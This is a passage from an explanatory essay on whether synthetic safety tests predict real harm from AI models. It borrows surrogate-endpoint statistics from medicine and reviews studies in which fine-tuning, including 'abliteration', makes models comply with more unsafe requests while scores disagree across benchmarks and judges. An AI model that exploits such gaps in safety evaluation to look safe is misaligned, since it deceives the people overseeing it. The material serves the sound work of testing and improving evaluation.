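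The FDA does not accept non-inferiority trials for this purpose. Such trials aim to show that a new treatment is not much worse than the existing one, but without a trial-level relationship nobody can say how large a drop in the response rate would be safe. The same objection applies to a developer who releases a new model because it scores about as well as the old one on a synthetic safety test. Unless the developer knows how effects on the test relate to effects in deployment, they can't say how large a drop in the score would be safe.

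*Treatment Strategies for Residual Disease following Neoadjuvant Chemotherapy*, a review, reports that European regulators have also endorsed the endpoint, and it attributes both agencies' decisions to the high correlation between response and clinical outcomes. That correlation is among individual patients and could not by itself justify endorsing the endpoint. The FDA's conditions make more sense as a way to limit the damage if the endpoint turns out to be a poor surrogate.

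The relationship may also be changing. Doctors increasingly give more drugs to patients who still have cancer at surgery, and the FDA cites a trial in which switching to a different drug at that point improved disease-free survival. If these treatments narrow the gap between patients with and without a complete response, an R-squared from older trials may not describe newer ones.

### Product changes as trials

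Schultzberg applies the method to AI systems by treating each product change as a trial. Change i has a true eval effect τ_Si and a true deployment effect τ_Yi, which is the effect that a sufficiently large A/B test would find. Across an intervention class, the trial-level R-squared is

R² = Ω_SY² / (Ω_SS × Ω_YY).

Here Ω_SS is the variance of the true eval effects across changes, Ω_YY is the variance of the true deployment effects, and Ω_SY is the covariance between them. The formula contains no measurements on individual users, so it doesn't matter that a generated conversation has no real customer to follow up.

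Schultzberg illustrates this with an invented customer-support agent. In the offline test, a judge decides whether each reply resolves the customer's problem correctly under company policy. The deployment outcome is the share of problems the agent resolves, meaning no human takes over and the customer doesn't get in touch again within seven days. The company has a log of 200 past changes, and the true R-squared is 0.6. The other parameters are as follows, in percentage points (or squared points for the variances).

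| | Eval effect | Deployment effect |
|---|---|---|
| Average across changes | 0.5 | 0.05 |
| Variance of the true effects | 4 | 0.09 |
| Standard error of one estimate | 1 | 0.3 |

These values imply a covariance of about 0.465. Dividing it by the variance of the eval effects gives a slope of about 0.12, so a change that raises the test score by one point more than another will, on average, raise the real resolution rate by 0.12 points more. R-squared gives neither the size nor the sign of this slope. It would still be 0.6 if higher test scores went with worse service, so a developer who reports only R-squared omits essential information.

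The approach depends on the assumption that past changes and the next one come from the same population of changes. Schultzberg calls this the strongest assumption in the paper. Drug researchers make a similar assumption when they use old chemotherapy trials to predict the effect of a new drug.

### Why neither level guarantees the other

The same notation shows how Schultzberg's two artificial sets of interventions work. In the set where Prentice's conditions hold but eval effects predict nothing, change i follows

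S = δ_i Z + ζ

Y = b_i S + ν,

where ζ and ν are independent noise. The change affects Y only through S. The eval effect is δ_i, which is 1 or 2, and the deployment effect is b_i × δ_i.

Schultzberg draws a number c_i, equally likely to be +1 or −1 and unrelated to δ_i, and sets b_i = c_i / δ_i. The deployment effect is then b_i δ_i = c_i, and because c_i is unrelated to δ_i, the trial-level R-squared is zero. Yet within any single change, the squared correlation between S and Y can be as close to 1 as desired, provided the noise ν is small enough.

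The other set has

S = δ_i Z + ζ

Y = δ_i Z + ν.

Now both effects equal δ_i, so the trial-level R-squared is 1. Among individuals who receive the same version, S and Y vary only because of unrelated noise, so the individual-level R-squared is zero. Prentice's central condition fails because S is only a noisy measure of the change's effect, so even among people with the same S, knowing which version they received improves the prediction of Y.

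Real systems are unlikely to be this extreme, and the proof does not show how often the two levels disagree in practice. But the case with a perfect trial-level relationship is encouraging for synthetic evaluation sets, because it means generated conversations could predict the effects of changes even if they don't resemble any particular customer's experience.

### How noise hides a relationship

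Developers have only estimates of the two effects, and noise in those estimates makes a relationship look weaker than it is. In the support-agent example, the estimated eval effects have a variance of 4 + 1² = 5, and the estimated deployment effects have a variance of 0.09 + 0.3² = 0.18. If the errors in the two estimates are unrelated, they don't change the covariance on average. Its square is still 0.216, but the denominator has grown:

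observed R² = 0.216 / (5 × 0.18) = 0.24.

The same result follows from reliability, the share of the variation in the estimates that reflects real differences between changes. Reliability is 4/5 = 0.8 for the eval effects and 0.09/0.18 = 0.5 for the deployment effects. Multiplying both by the true R-squared gives 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.24. Statisticians call this shrinkage attenuation. A company that took the 0.24 at face value might discard a useful test. Collecting more changes measured with the same precision would not help, because the estimate would converge on 0.24.

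The analyst can correct for noise by using the standard errors of the estimates to calculate its approximate variance, then subtracting that from the observed variance. Subtracting 1 from 5 and 0.09 from 0.18 restores the original variances of 4 and 0.09, and 0.216 / (4 × 0.09) = 0.6.

The correction is less exact with a limited number of changes. Schultzberg simulated 1,000 logs of 200 changes each for several levels of noise. The results below are for a true R-squared of 0.5. "Typical error" means the root-mean-square error, which reflects both bias and scatter.

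| Noise variance relative to variance of true effects | Bias, uncorrected | Typical error, uncorrected | Bias, corrected | Typical error, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half | −0.276 | 0.280 | +0.007 | 0.108 |
| Equal | −0.369 | 0.372 | +0.034 | 0.174 |
| Double | −0.439 | 0.440 | +0.075 | 0.284 |

The correction removes most of the bias, but the estimates remain scattered. With noise equal to signal, a developer whose test has a true R-squared of 0.5 could easily get 0.35 or 0.65, even with 200 past changes. When the true value was 0.2 and the noise was double the signal, the correction increased the typical error from 0.173 to 0.244. A developer should therefore report an interval with the corrected figure. In one set of simulations with 100 to 400 changes, 95 percent intervals contained the true value 92 to 94 percent of the time.

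The correction also needs accurate standard errors and separate data for the two estimates. When Schultzberg made the reported standard errors 20 percent too small, a true R-squared of 0.60 was estimated at 0.34 on average. Correlated errors are more dangerous because they make a test look better than it is. The same true R-squared was estimated at 0.86 when the errors had a correlation of 0.3, and at 0.98 when the correlation was 0.5. Errors could be correlated if a judge scored the same real conversations that the A/B test used to measure the outcome. Medical researchers can't avoid this overlap, so their models include it. A developer can usually avoid it by running the test on separate conversations.

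Subtracting noise doesn't remove systematic error. If a judge is more lenient towards one version than the other, a larger test makes the estimated difference between them more precise but leaves it biased.

### The shortage of paired effects

For safety, the main obstacle is that few developers have a long record of changes whose effects were measured both on the test and in use. Schultzberg warns that even for ordinary product metrics, a single team's log is likely to be so small that estimation error matters. Some companies have begun to compare changes in judge scores with business results across deployed versions. But safety comparisons require far more traffic, because harmful answers are rare.

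Suppose about 0.35 percent of the bank chatbot's real conversations contain a harmful answer, and the true effects of different changes on that rate have a standard deviation of 0.05 percentage points. To keep the noise variance no larger than the signal variance, the bank would need about 28,000 real conversations per version. Testing 200 changes, each with an old and a new version, would take more than 11 million conversations, and a person or an automated system would have to check each one for harm. With only 2,000 conversations per version, the noise variance would be about 14 times the signal variance, far beyond anything in Schultzberg's simulations. If the true R-squared were 0.6 and the eval effects had a reliability of 0.8, the uncorrected R-squared would be about 0.03, too low for the bank to tell a good test from a worthless one.

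A smaller log is easier to assemble but supports much weaker conclusions. With ten pairs of effects, as in the breast cancer analysis, an ordinary correlation must reach an R-squared of about 0.40 before it differs significantly from zero at the 5 percent level. Assembling even those ten pairs required an international working group and two decades of published trials.

Safety logs are also likely to contain only changes that passed the safety test, because a responsible developer won't expose customers to a version that did badly on it. Schultzberg shows that correcting for noise can then make the test look better than it is, even though the narrower range of eval effects would by itself make it look weaker. In one example, the true effects on the test and in use each have a variance of 1, the true R-squared is 0.6, the noise variances are 0.5, and the log includes only changes with above-average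 eval results. The variance of the recorded eval effects is then only about 0.55. Subtracting 0.5 for noise leaves almost nothing in the denominator, so the calculation gives an impossible R-squared above 1, which the software reduces to exactly 1, making the test appear perfect. A developer can correct for this by modeling the selection, but only if someone knows or can reconstruct the rule that decided which changes went ahead.

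Medical researchers with few trials sometimes treat each hospital in a larger study as a separate trial. A developer could similarly split one A/B test by country or type of customer. This would produce more pairs of effects, but all from the same change. They would show how the relationship varies between groups of customers, not whether it holds for the next fine-tuning. The developer could also fill the log faster by combining prompt edits, fine-tunings and model replacements, but might then find a correlation that doesn't hold within any one type of change.

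## Why a strong correlation can fail when the system is changed

In 2007 the statisticians Hua Chen, Zhi Geng and Jinzhu Jia named the pattern behind the CAST deaths the surrogate paradox. An intervention improves a surrogate that is positively associated with the outcome, but worsens the outcome itself. They showed that this can happen even when the surrogate meets Prentice's criteria. *Novel Criteria to Exclude the Surrogate Paradox and Their Optimalities* describes a version in which raising the surrogate causes the outcome to improve on average, yet the treatment still does harm on average.

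In 2013, the epidemiologist Tyler VanderWeele described three ways the paradox can arise. The intervention may affect the outcome without going through the surrogate, the surrogate and the outcome may share a cause, or the intervention may improve the surrogate in cases where the surrogate has little effect on the outcome. Each has its own causal diagram, in which an arrow from A to B means that changing A changes B.

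### A direct effect on the outcome

Here the fine-tuning affects harm both through the flagged behaviour and independently of it. In the bank's case, the independent effect came from the loss of fraud warnings, which the judge didn't check for.

How badly this misleads a developer depends on how the direct effect varies from one change to the next. Buyse and colleagues illustrate this with a drug's long-term toxicity. Improvements in the surrogate can still predict longer survival if the toxicity is unrelated to the surrogate, but they may predict no survival benefit if the toxicity grows in proportion to the benefit that comes through the surrogate.

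In the bank example, each percentage point of flags removed prevented 0.19 points of harm. Suppose every fine-tuning also adds a fixed 0.3 points of harm because some fraud warnings disappear. A change that removes 5 points of flags still lowers harm by 0.65 points, while one that removes a single point raises it by 0.11. The test is still useful in this case, because bigger improvements on it still mean better results in use, and the developer could find the break-even point of about 1.6 points from past changes. But suppose stronger fine-tuning removes more warnings, adding 0.25 points of harm for each point of flags removed. Then each point gained on the test adds 0.06 points of harm overall, so releasing the change with the best score would do the most harm.

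### A shared cause

In the second diagram, arrows run from a background factor to both the surrogate and the outcome, so the two rise and fall together whether or not the surrogate affects the outcome.

Suppose a judge scores the bank's real conversations for safety, and experienced customers have cleaner conversations and also lose less money. Let U be the customer's experience, and let Z be 1 for the fine-tuned chatbot and 0 for the old one. Higher values of S and Y are safer:

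S = U + Z + e

Y = U − 0.2S + ν.

The −0.2 means that a cleaner transcript does slight harm, perhaps because the chatbot produces it by ending awkward conversations early. If U has variance 1 and the noise terms e and ν have variances of 0.25 and 0.05, the correlation between S and Y is 0.80 among customers of either version, and a regression of Y on S has a slope of 0.6. The fine-tuning raises every score by 1, so the regression predicts that Y will rise by 0.6, but the fine-tuning actually lowers Y by 0.2.

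The regression fails because the fine-tuning changes how much experience a given score reflects. A customer who scores 2 with the new chatbot gets one of those points from the fine-tuning, and so has less experience, on average, than a customer who scored 2 with the old one. That difference lowers the outcome by 0.8 points, and 0.6 − 0.8 = −0.2.

Assigning customers to the two versions at random doesn't remove this shared cause. Margueritte, Krijthe and colleagues (2026), in *Learning plug-in surrogate endpoints for randomized experiments*, warn against the common practice of regressing the outcome on many candidate measurements and using the prediction as a surrogate. This can favour measurements that predict the outcome well but that the treatment doesn't affect. A developer who weighted the items of a safety suite by how well they predicted past incidents could make the same mistake.

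### Effects on different cases

The third diagram has only two arrows, one from the fine-tuning to the score and one from the score to harm. Suppose a judge scores conversations from 1 to 10, where higher is safer, and the risk of harm depends only on the score.

| | Share of conversations | Score, old → new | Harm, old → new |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday questions | 90% | 7 → 9 | 0.2% → 0.1% |
| Scams in progress | 10% | 5 → 3 | 5% → 15% |
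| All conversations | 100% | 6.8 → 8.4 | 0.68% → 1.59% |

The average score rises by 1.6 points, but harm more than doubles, even though Prentice's central condition holds exactly and a higher score always means a lower risk. This happens because the fine-tuning improved conversations that were already nearly harmless and worsened the few in which a lower score is dangerous. Any developer who reports only a mean score is exposed to this failure, but it is the easiest of the three to catch because the full set of scores is available before release.

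### Conditions that exclude the paradox

Write S⁰ and Y⁰ for the surrogate and outcome under the old version, and S¹ and Y¹ for the same quantities under the new one. *Meta-Analysis of High-Dimensional Surrogate Markers* (2026) lists three conditions, taken from earlier work by Parast and colleagues, that together exclude the paradox:

1. P(Yᵃ > y | Sᵃ = s) rises with s under either version a. Higher scores go with better outcomes.
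2. P(S¹ > s) ≥ P(S⁰ > s) for every s. The new version does at least as well at every cut-off, and not only on average.
3. P(Y¹ > y | S¹ = s) ≥ P(Y⁰ > y | S⁰ = s) for every s. At any given score, outcomes under the new version are no worse.

We can split the change from the old version to the new one into two steps. The first changes the scores but keeps the old version's outcomes at each score. The scores shift upwards (second condition), which can only help (first condition). The second step replaces the old version's outcomes at each score with the new version's, which can also only help (third condition).

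The scam example violates the second condition because the share of conversations scoring above 4 falls from 100 to 90 percent. The lost fraud warnings and the customers' experience violate the third. The conditions are sufficient but not necessary, so a change that violates one may still be harmless.

A developer can check the first condition on old traffic if it has scores and outcomes for the same conversations, though only under the old version. It can check the second offline by comparing two sets of scores. The third requires outcomes under the new version, and a developer who had those would hardly need the surrogate. *Novel Criteria to Exclude the Surrogate Paradox and Their Optimalities* offers conditions that are testable because they involve only observed data, but before a release the developer has observed no outcomes of the new version. Chen, Geng and Jia proposed the term "consistent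 surrogate". Margueritte and colleagues describe it as a surrogate for which multiplying the treatment's effect on the surrogate by the surrogate's effect on the outcome gives the right sign for the treatment's effect on the outcome. This definition doesn't provide a way to check whether a surrogate is consistent.

Neither a single-trial analysis like Prentice's nor a trial-level one fully removes the risk, as *Incorporating Covariates into Measures of Surrogate Paradox Risk* notes.

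### A correlation of 0.95 and a wrong prediction

Most evidence for safety tests comes from comparing models, and a simple case shows how little such a comparison can reveal about fine-tuning. Suppose a model's score on a synthetic evaluation set, S, and its safety in deployment, Y, both reflect its general capability, C:

S = C + e₁

Y = C + e₂.

Higher values are safer. Capability has variance 1 across models, and the two independent errors each have variance 0.05. S and Y therefore each have variance 1.05, and their covariance is 1, so their correlation is 1/1.05, or about 0.95, which few real safety tests could match.

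Now the developer fine-tunes every model on examples that resemble the test. This adds 1 to every S and takes 0.3 from every Y. Leaving out the errors, three models would move like this:

| Capability | Before: test, deployment | After: test, deployment |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | −1, −1 | 0, −1.3 |
| 0 | 0, 0 | 1, −0.3 |
| 1 | 1, 1 | 2, 0.7 |

Adding a constant to a variable doesn't change its correlations, so the correlation among the fine-tuned models is still 0.95, and the test ranks them as well as before. But a regression fitted to the original models has a slope of 0.95, so it predicts that fine-tuning will produce a gain of 0.95, when it actually produces a loss of 0.3.

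The prediction is too high by 1.25, about four times the typical scatter around the regression line (0.31). Measuring the deployment safety of one fine-tuned model would probably reveal the error, but recomputing the correlation would not, however many fine-tuned models the developer added. Even a sample with equal numbers of original and fine-tuned models still has a correlation of 0.78, which would not raise much suspicion.

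A log of changes would be more informative. If the fine-tunings differ in strength, and one of strength k raises S by k and lowers Y by 0.3k, the eval effects predict the deployment effects perfectly. The trial-level R-squared is 1 and the slope is −0.3, so a fine-tuning that raises the eval score makes the deployment outcome worse. The developer needs several changes to learn this, because any measurement that the treatment affects can be multiplied by some number to match a single effect on the outcome exactly, as Margueritte and colleagues show under mild assumptions.

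The figures here are invented, and only experiments can show how far apart real fine-tuning moves the two quantities. The algebra shows that a correlation across models, however high, does not limit how large that gap can be.

### How pooling creates a relationship

A log of changes can also mislead if it mixes different kinds of changes. Schultzberg proves this with an example of two equally common classes of change. Within each class, the eval effects and deployment effects vary independently, both with variance 1, so R-squared is 0. But the average effect is −3 on both measures in one class and +3 on both in the other.

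Pooling adds the differences between the classes to the variation within them. Each variance becomes 1 + 3² = 10 and the covariance becomes 3² = 9, so

R² = 9² / (10 × 10) = 0.81.

In the pooled log, the eval effect predicts the deployment effect only because it indicates which class a change belongs to, and each class has its own average deployment effect. The developer already knows whether the next change is a prompt edit or a new model, so the eval effect adds no information about its deployment effect. The pooled R-squared can still be arbitrarily close to 1 if the class averages are far enough apart.

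Schultzberg also simulated a less extreme mixture of changes, some meant to resemble prompt edits, with an R-squared of 0.72, and others meant to resemble model replacements, with an R-squared of 0.02. The pooled R-squared was 0.27, far from the value for either kind of change. A release rule fitted to the pooled log was designed so that at most 5 percent of the changes it accepted would fail to help users. It accepted 9.8 percent of the model replacements, and 10.6 percent of those failed to help. A rule fitted to model replacements alone would have sent all of them to an A/B test.

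He recommends deciding on the classes before estimating anything, and proposes two checks. The slope relating deployment effects to eval effects should be the same in each class, and the fitted relationship should predict the results of changes left out of the fitting. Both checks can miss the problem in his first example. The slope there is zero in each class, so the first check passes even though the pooled slope is 0.9. The second can pass too, because if the analyst leaves out changes from both classes, the pooled line will fit them well on average. The analyst has to make the second check within each class, where the pooled line would predict badly.

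### Comparing models of very different capability

Schultzberg calls validation across models the extreme case of pooling. The models differ enormously in capability, but the developer applies the relationship found across them to a small change in one product.

Part of the problem is that a correlation depends on how varied the sample is. *Evaluation of surrogate measures of insulin sensitivity*, which concerns simpler substitutes for a laborious medical measurement, warns that a wider range of subjects generally gives a higher correlation, and that a few outliers can have a large influence. In the example with S and Y, the correlation is the variance of capability divided by that variance plus 0.05. It is 0.95 when the variance is 1, but among models of similar capability it falls to 0.50 at a variance of 0.05 and to 0.17 at a variance of 0.01. The test is equally precise in all three samples,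 so a researcher can raise the correlation without improving the test by including some small, old models.

The 2024 Safetywashing analysis found that about half of the safety benchmarks it examined correlated highly with general capability. It used ordinary benchmarks to give dozens of open language models a capability score, then correlated that score with the models' results on safety benchmarks. The highly correlated benchmarks included tests of truthfulness, alignment with human preferences and resistance to a fixed set of adversarial inputs. Tests of bias and of resistance to attacks that adapt to the model had relatively low correlations. The correlations were negative for sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and dangerous knowledge, meaning that more capable models tended to do worse.

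Newer models have long surpassed the ones in that analysis, and its researchers expected the correlations to change as models improved. The analysis also didn't measure deployment outcomes. But it makes a shared cause a serious possible explanation for any reported agreement between a safety benchmark and real-world results across models. If a benchmark and a deployment outcome each correlate at 0.9 with capability and have nothing else in common, they correlate with each other at 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81.

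That correlation isn't spurious. More capable models may be safer in some respects, and a customer choosing between an old model and a new one could reasonably use the benchmark. But the benchmark is of little help to a developer whose fine-tuning doesn't change capability. A reasonable precaution is to remove the part of both measurements that capability predicts and correlate what is left. In the example with S and Y, that would leave only the two independent errors, which have zero correlation. A high correlation after this adjustment would be more encouraging, though it would still compare different models rather than changes to a model.

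### Grouping cases by how the surrogate would respond

If intervening can change a correlation, a prediction has to rely on something that stays fixed. In 2002, Frangakis and Rubin proposed principal stratification, which groups people by the surrogate values they would have under each of two treatments. Treatment can't change a person's group, because the group is defined by the values under both treatments. Principal surrogacy is based on these groups.

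According to *Hard, harder, hardest*, a paper on why good surrogates are so difficult to find, researchers hope to see that the treatment has little or no effect on the outcome among people whose surrogate value would be the same with or without it, and some effect among people whose surrogate value it would change.

For the bank, customers are grouped by whether the judge would flag their simulated twin with each version. The figures below show one possible breakdown of the failed fine-tuning, in which flags fell from 10 to 5 percent and harm rose from 2.9 to 3.85 percent.

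| Twin flagged with | Share of customers | Harm, old version | Harm, new version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither version | 89% | 1% | 3% |
| Old version only | 6% | 20% | 3% |
| New version only | 1% | 1% | 20% |
| Both versions | 4% | 20% | 20% |

The first row gives the failure away. For these customers the test result doesn't change, but harm triples.

The same breakdown helps answer a stricter question about individuals. *On the Individual Surrogate Paradox* (2017) defines the individual paradox as a treatment harming more people on the outcome than on the surrogate. Nobody can directly count the customers whom only the new version would harm, because each customer talks to only one version, but the overall harm rates put their share between 0.95 and 3.85 percent. The share of twins newly flagged is 1 percent, which falls within that range, so the overall rates don't settle whether the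 paradox occurs. The rates within groups show that it does, because at least 2 percent of the first row and 19 percent of the third must be newly harmed. Together they make up at least 1.97 percent of all customers, almost twice the share of twins newly flagged.

In medicine, researchers can't draw up such a table, because they see only one of each patient's two surrogate values. With flag rates of 10 and 5 percent, the "new version only" row could hold anywhere from 0 to 5 percent of cases. Researchers often assume that treatment never worsens anyone's surrogate, which would make that row empty. For the bank, this assumption would be false, and no one could tell from the two flag rates alone. Margueritte and colleagues show that even with infinitely many randomised trials, researchers couldn't determine how a treatment's effect on an individual's surrogate relates to its effect on that individual's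 outcome.

A developer with simulated twins is in a better position if it builds each twin from what it knew before the real conversation began. The comparison within each row is then fair even if the twins are poor copies. But the developer has to assume that a twin's pair of results is informative about how the real customer's two conversations would have gone. The harm rates also come from an A/B test of this particular fine-tuning, and the next fine-tuning will sort customers differently.

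The definition also leaves a gap because it requires the treatment to affect the outcome in people whose surrogate changes, but doesn't require the effect to be good. A treatment that improved the surrogate in some people and harmed those same people would satisfy the definition.

### Stating what must stay the same

Pearl and Bareinboim (2014), in *External Validity*, define transportability as a licence to transfer causal effects learned in experiments to a new population where researchers can conduct only observational studies. They complain that the literature on generalising results consists mostly of lists of threats to validity. Researchers, they say, prefer to "declare threats in public and make assumptions in private" because citing threats looks prudent, while stating an assumption invites criticism.

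They use a selection diagram, which is an ordinary causal diagram with an extra marker at each variable whose mechanism may differ between the two populations. Where there is no marker, the researcher is assuming that the mechanism is the same in both. The researcher can then apply a set of algebraic rules to the diagram to determine whether the effect can be transferred and which data that would require. *A General Algorithm for Deciding Transportability of Experimental Results* (Bareinboim, 2013) extends this to arbitrary diagrams, with a way to determine whether the populations share enough to transfer the effect despite their differences.

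In the simplest case, two populations differ only in how common each type of conversation is. Suppose an A/B test in one country shows that fine-tuning a model lowers harm by 0.1 percentage points in everyday conversations and by 4 points in scams, which make up 10 percent of conversations. The overall reduction is 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 4 = 0.49 points. In a country where scams make up 30 percent, it would be 0.7 × 0.1 + 0.3 × 4 = 1.27 points. This calculation can replace an experiment in the second country if the effect within each type of conversation is the same there.

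For a surrogate, Margueritte and colleagues write the assumption as two equalities between past data and the coming experiment. With X for the characteristics recorded beforehand and Z for the treatment,

P(S | X, Z) is the same in both, and

P(Y | X, S) is the same in both.

Using a surrogate in a new setting relies on two assumptions. The first is that the treatment affects the surrogate the same way as before. A developer can largely avoid relying on this by running the new version on the test. The second is that a given test result carries the same risk as before for the same kind of customer. The developer has to rely on this whenever the test replaces an outcome.

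Fine-tuning can break that equality. In the example with a correlation of 0.95, the average deployment outcome at any given test score fell by 1.25. A selection diagram for that case would need markers at both the test score and the outcome, and reweighting old data could not then supply the answer. If the developer had left out the marker at the outcome, they would have reached the wrong prediction by following the rules. Pearl and Bareinboim acknowledge that causal assumptions can't be deduced from non-experimental data, and they ask only that investigators state assumptions they are prepared to defend on scientific grounds.

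The trial-level approach relies on a weaker assumption in one respect. Fine-tuning can alter the link between score and harm, as long as fine-tunings of that kind tend to alter it in a similar way, so the developer could have learned from a log of past fine-tunings that the slope was −0.3. But the developer must assume that the next change is of the same kind as those in the log, and for a new training method or base model, that remains a judgement until someone measures the change's effect in deployment.

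## What fine-tuning does to safety test results

Experiments on real models show that fine-tunings of the same kind can have quite different effects. Fine-tuning changes the model's behaviour, which is what the test should detect. It can also change what a given score means, if the fine-tuned model fails on different prompts or in different situations from the original. And it can change how accurately the judge labels the replies.

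Most of these experiments compare one safety test with another, or apply one test before and after training. None followed a fine-tuned model into use and measured harm to real users, so they show that test results stop agreeing but not how much deployment outcomes changed. The disagreements still matter to developers because, if fine-tuning improves the result on one test and worsens it on another, at least one test gives the wrong direction of change for any deployment outcome that both are supposed to predict.

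### Changes in the model's behaviour

Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, trained two small open models, Llama-3.2-1B and Mistral-7B, on two collections of ordinary questions and answers that contained nothing about safety. They then gave each model 440 unsafe requests from the SORRY-Bench benchmark and used a classifier to count how many it fulfilled. Both models fulfilled a substantially larger share of the requests after training on either collection.

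They repeated each training run with five random seeds, the numbers that fix a run's random choices, and kept everything else the same. In the most extreme case, the model fulfilled 73 percent of the requests with one seed and 82 percent with another, a gap of about 40 requests. Five scores that span 9 points typically have a standard deviation of about 4 points. With that much variation, a developer who tried two training recipes once each would need to see a difference of about 11 points before attributing it to the recipe.

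Repeated tests of a single model also gave varying results, because models choose their words partly at random. The fine-tuned models generally varied more than the originals. When a user asked for abuse aimed at Asian students, one fine-tuned Llama model rebuked the user in one run and wrote the abuse in another. Raising the temperature, the setting that controls this randomness, increased average harmfulness in the Llama models but made no discernible difference in the Mistral models.

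The bank releases one particular model, so it has to test that model but doesn't need to know what other seeds would have produced. If the bank tests this month's training run, then retrains with the same recipe and releases the new version without testing it, its log will pair the first run's effect on the eval with the second run's effect in deployment.

The loss of safety seems to come mainly from new material in the training data. When Fraser and colleagues trained the Llama model on its own answers to the same questions, it became only slightly less safe. Fine-tuning doesn't always make a model less safe, either. GPT-4o-mini became less likely to fulfil unsafe requests after fine-tuning through OpenAI's service, which the researchers take as a sign that OpenAI had built in safeguards.

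*Introspecting Alignment Shifts Beyond Behaviors Implanted Through Fine-Tuning* (Yoshida, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and colleagues, 2026) covers a much larger collection of models and shows how the changes differ by type of risk. The researchers downloaded 213 fine-tuned models from the public repository Hugging Face, 121 based on Qwen3-14B and 92 on Gemma3-12B. They gave each model 1,523 harmful requests in 13 categories. A judge scored every reply from 1 (refusal) to 5 (full compliance), and the researchers compared each model's average score in each category with that of the model it was fine-tuned from.

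The fine-tuned models were riskier on average in many categories. The Qwen models showed relatively large increases in risk for disinformation, cyberattacks and fraud, but both families became safer on copyright. In many categories the standard deviation across models was larger than the average change, so the average is a poor predictor of how further fine-tuning will affect a model's safety.

These models aren't a random sample of ordinary fine-tunings. The list includes one model trained on insecure code and several trained to refuse harmful requests. Seventeen of the Qwen models are snapshots from a few training runs by one group. The averages could easily differ in another collection, but the choice of models is less likely to explain the wide variation.

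A bank that looks only at the overall score could miss a rise in the fraud score, the change most likely to hurt its customers. Fraud accounts for 133 of the 1,523 requests, or about 9 percent. Yoshida and colleagues call a category "substantially riskier" if its average score rises by at least 0.6. If fraud rose by exactly that much and nothing else changed, the average over all requests would rise by 0.05, which is within the range they call "largely unchanged" for a single category.

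The subject of the training data doesn't determine whether fine-tuning makes a model safer or less safe. In *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control* (2026), seven of 14 medical models had a lower rate of safety violations than their general-purpose counterparts, and the average difference was not statistically significant. The UltraMedical models were consistently safer than their counterparts, while Meditron3, OpenBioLLM and the Aloe models were less safe. In *JMedEthicBench* (2026), a test of medical safety in Japanese, medical fine-tuning lowered the safety score of Qwen3-8B from 5.60 to 4.50 and that of Qwen3-32B from 6.40 to 4.85. The two studies used different models and tests, so they don't contradict each other, but they suggest that "medical fine-tuning" is too broad to treat as a single kind of intervention.

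Inspecting the training data cannot replace testing the fine-tuned model. *Aligned Data Can Induce Misalignment via Context Confusion* (2026) describes models that were trained on examples that were all acceptable in their own setting, but then carried the same behaviour into settings where it was inappropriate. On tests of gender equality, the rate of misaligned answers rose from 0.6–3.4 percent, depending on the model, to 29.2–51.1 percent.

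Good performance on the intended task also offers little reassurance about safety. *SPQR* (Alam, Saadi and colleagues, 2025) found that image generators with safety training could produce explicit or violent pictures again after fine-tuning on harmless images, while picture quality stayed high.

### Changes in what a score means

Safety tests don't all register the same underlying change after fine-tuning, so a developer can't simply choose the cheapest one. *SafeTune* (2026), which presents a software library for measuring the effects of fine-tuning, reports that one Llama-type model with medical fine-tuning scored 0.795 on HarmBench and 0.221 on AdvBench, two collections of harmful requests.

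Whether fine-tuning raises or lowers a model's measured rate of harmful replies can also depend on the test. In *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*, Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on school mathematics problems. The fine-tuned model gave harmful replies much less often than the original on SORRY-Bench, but more often on BeaverTails-Intent, another set of harmful requests. The same classifier, Llama Guard, labelled both sets of replies, so the reversal came from the prompts.

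Changing the classifier can have a similar effect. For a smaller Llama model, Vishnubhotla and colleagues found that the rate of harmful replies fell as training continued while the rate of compliance with unsafe requests rose. Both results can be correct, because a model can comply with an unsafe request and still give a harmless answer.

A count of fulfilled requests can miss large differences in how toxic the replies are. In an example from Fraser and colleagues, two fine-tuned models received a request for insults to use on a mother-in-law at Easter dinner. One produced a bland remark about the economy and the other a stream of abuse. The classifier marked both as fulfilling the request, but a separate toxicity score, which runs from 0 to 1, was 0.04 for the first reply and 0.90 for the second. Fine-tuning made the hateful replies of the Mistral models more toxic on average, with much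 less change for the Llama models. Two models with the same rise in failures could therefore differ in how much harm they do.

Khan and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Safety Benchmarks as Measurement Instruments*, separated the influence of prompts from that of scoring. They split each of five safety benchmarks into its prompts and its scorer, which is the judge model with its instructions and threshold. Thirteen open models answered every prompt once, and every scorer labelled every answer, giving 25 combinations of prompt set and scorer. Four of the models were standard releases, six were popular fine-tuned versions, and three were "abliterated", meaning modified to stop them refusing.

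Changing the scorer shifted the measured rate of unsafe replies more than changing the prompts did. The typical standard deviation was 15.5 percentage points across scorers and 9.9 points across prompt sets. The researchers call this suggestive, since it held for only 8 of the 13 models. One scorer was nearly useless for comparisons because it marked 97 percent of replies as unsafe on its own benchmark, ForbiddenQuestions. The other four scorers marked 12 to 45 percent of the same replies as unsafe.

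After dropping that scorer, Khan and Hadfield-Menell ranked the models by safety in each of the remaining 20 combinations. The safest and least safe models mostly kept their places. The three with the least stable ranks were all fine-tuned for a specialist field:

| Model | Field | Positions spanned, out of 13 |
|---|---|---|
| WiroAI-Finance | Finance | 9 |
| Meditron3 | Medicine | 6 |
| Llama-Finance-8B | Finance | 6 |

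This doesn't prove that fine-tuning caused the instability. The unstable models were in the middle of the ranking, where a model can move in both directions and small differences in score can change its position. If instability had nothing to do with fine-tuning, the three least stable models would still all come from the six fine-tuned ones about 7 percent of the time. The study ranks different models against each other, so it doesn't measure how far fine-tuning moved any model from its original version. Even so, a bank choosing between two finance models could make the opposite choice if it switched benchmarks.

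The benchmarks ranked models much more consistently on some harms than others. The average rank correlation between benchmarks was 0.84 for fraud but 0.29 for privacy. Within the same benchmark, the correlation between privacy and other harms was 0.69, so a model's privacy ranking depended more on who had written the test than on anything specific to privacy. A developer whose tests produce similar rankings for fraud can't assume that they will also do so for leaks of personal data.

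### Clean results after further training

A developer who finds a problem will usually train the model further to remove it, then run the same test again. The second result can be clean even though the problem remains in situations the test doesn't cover.

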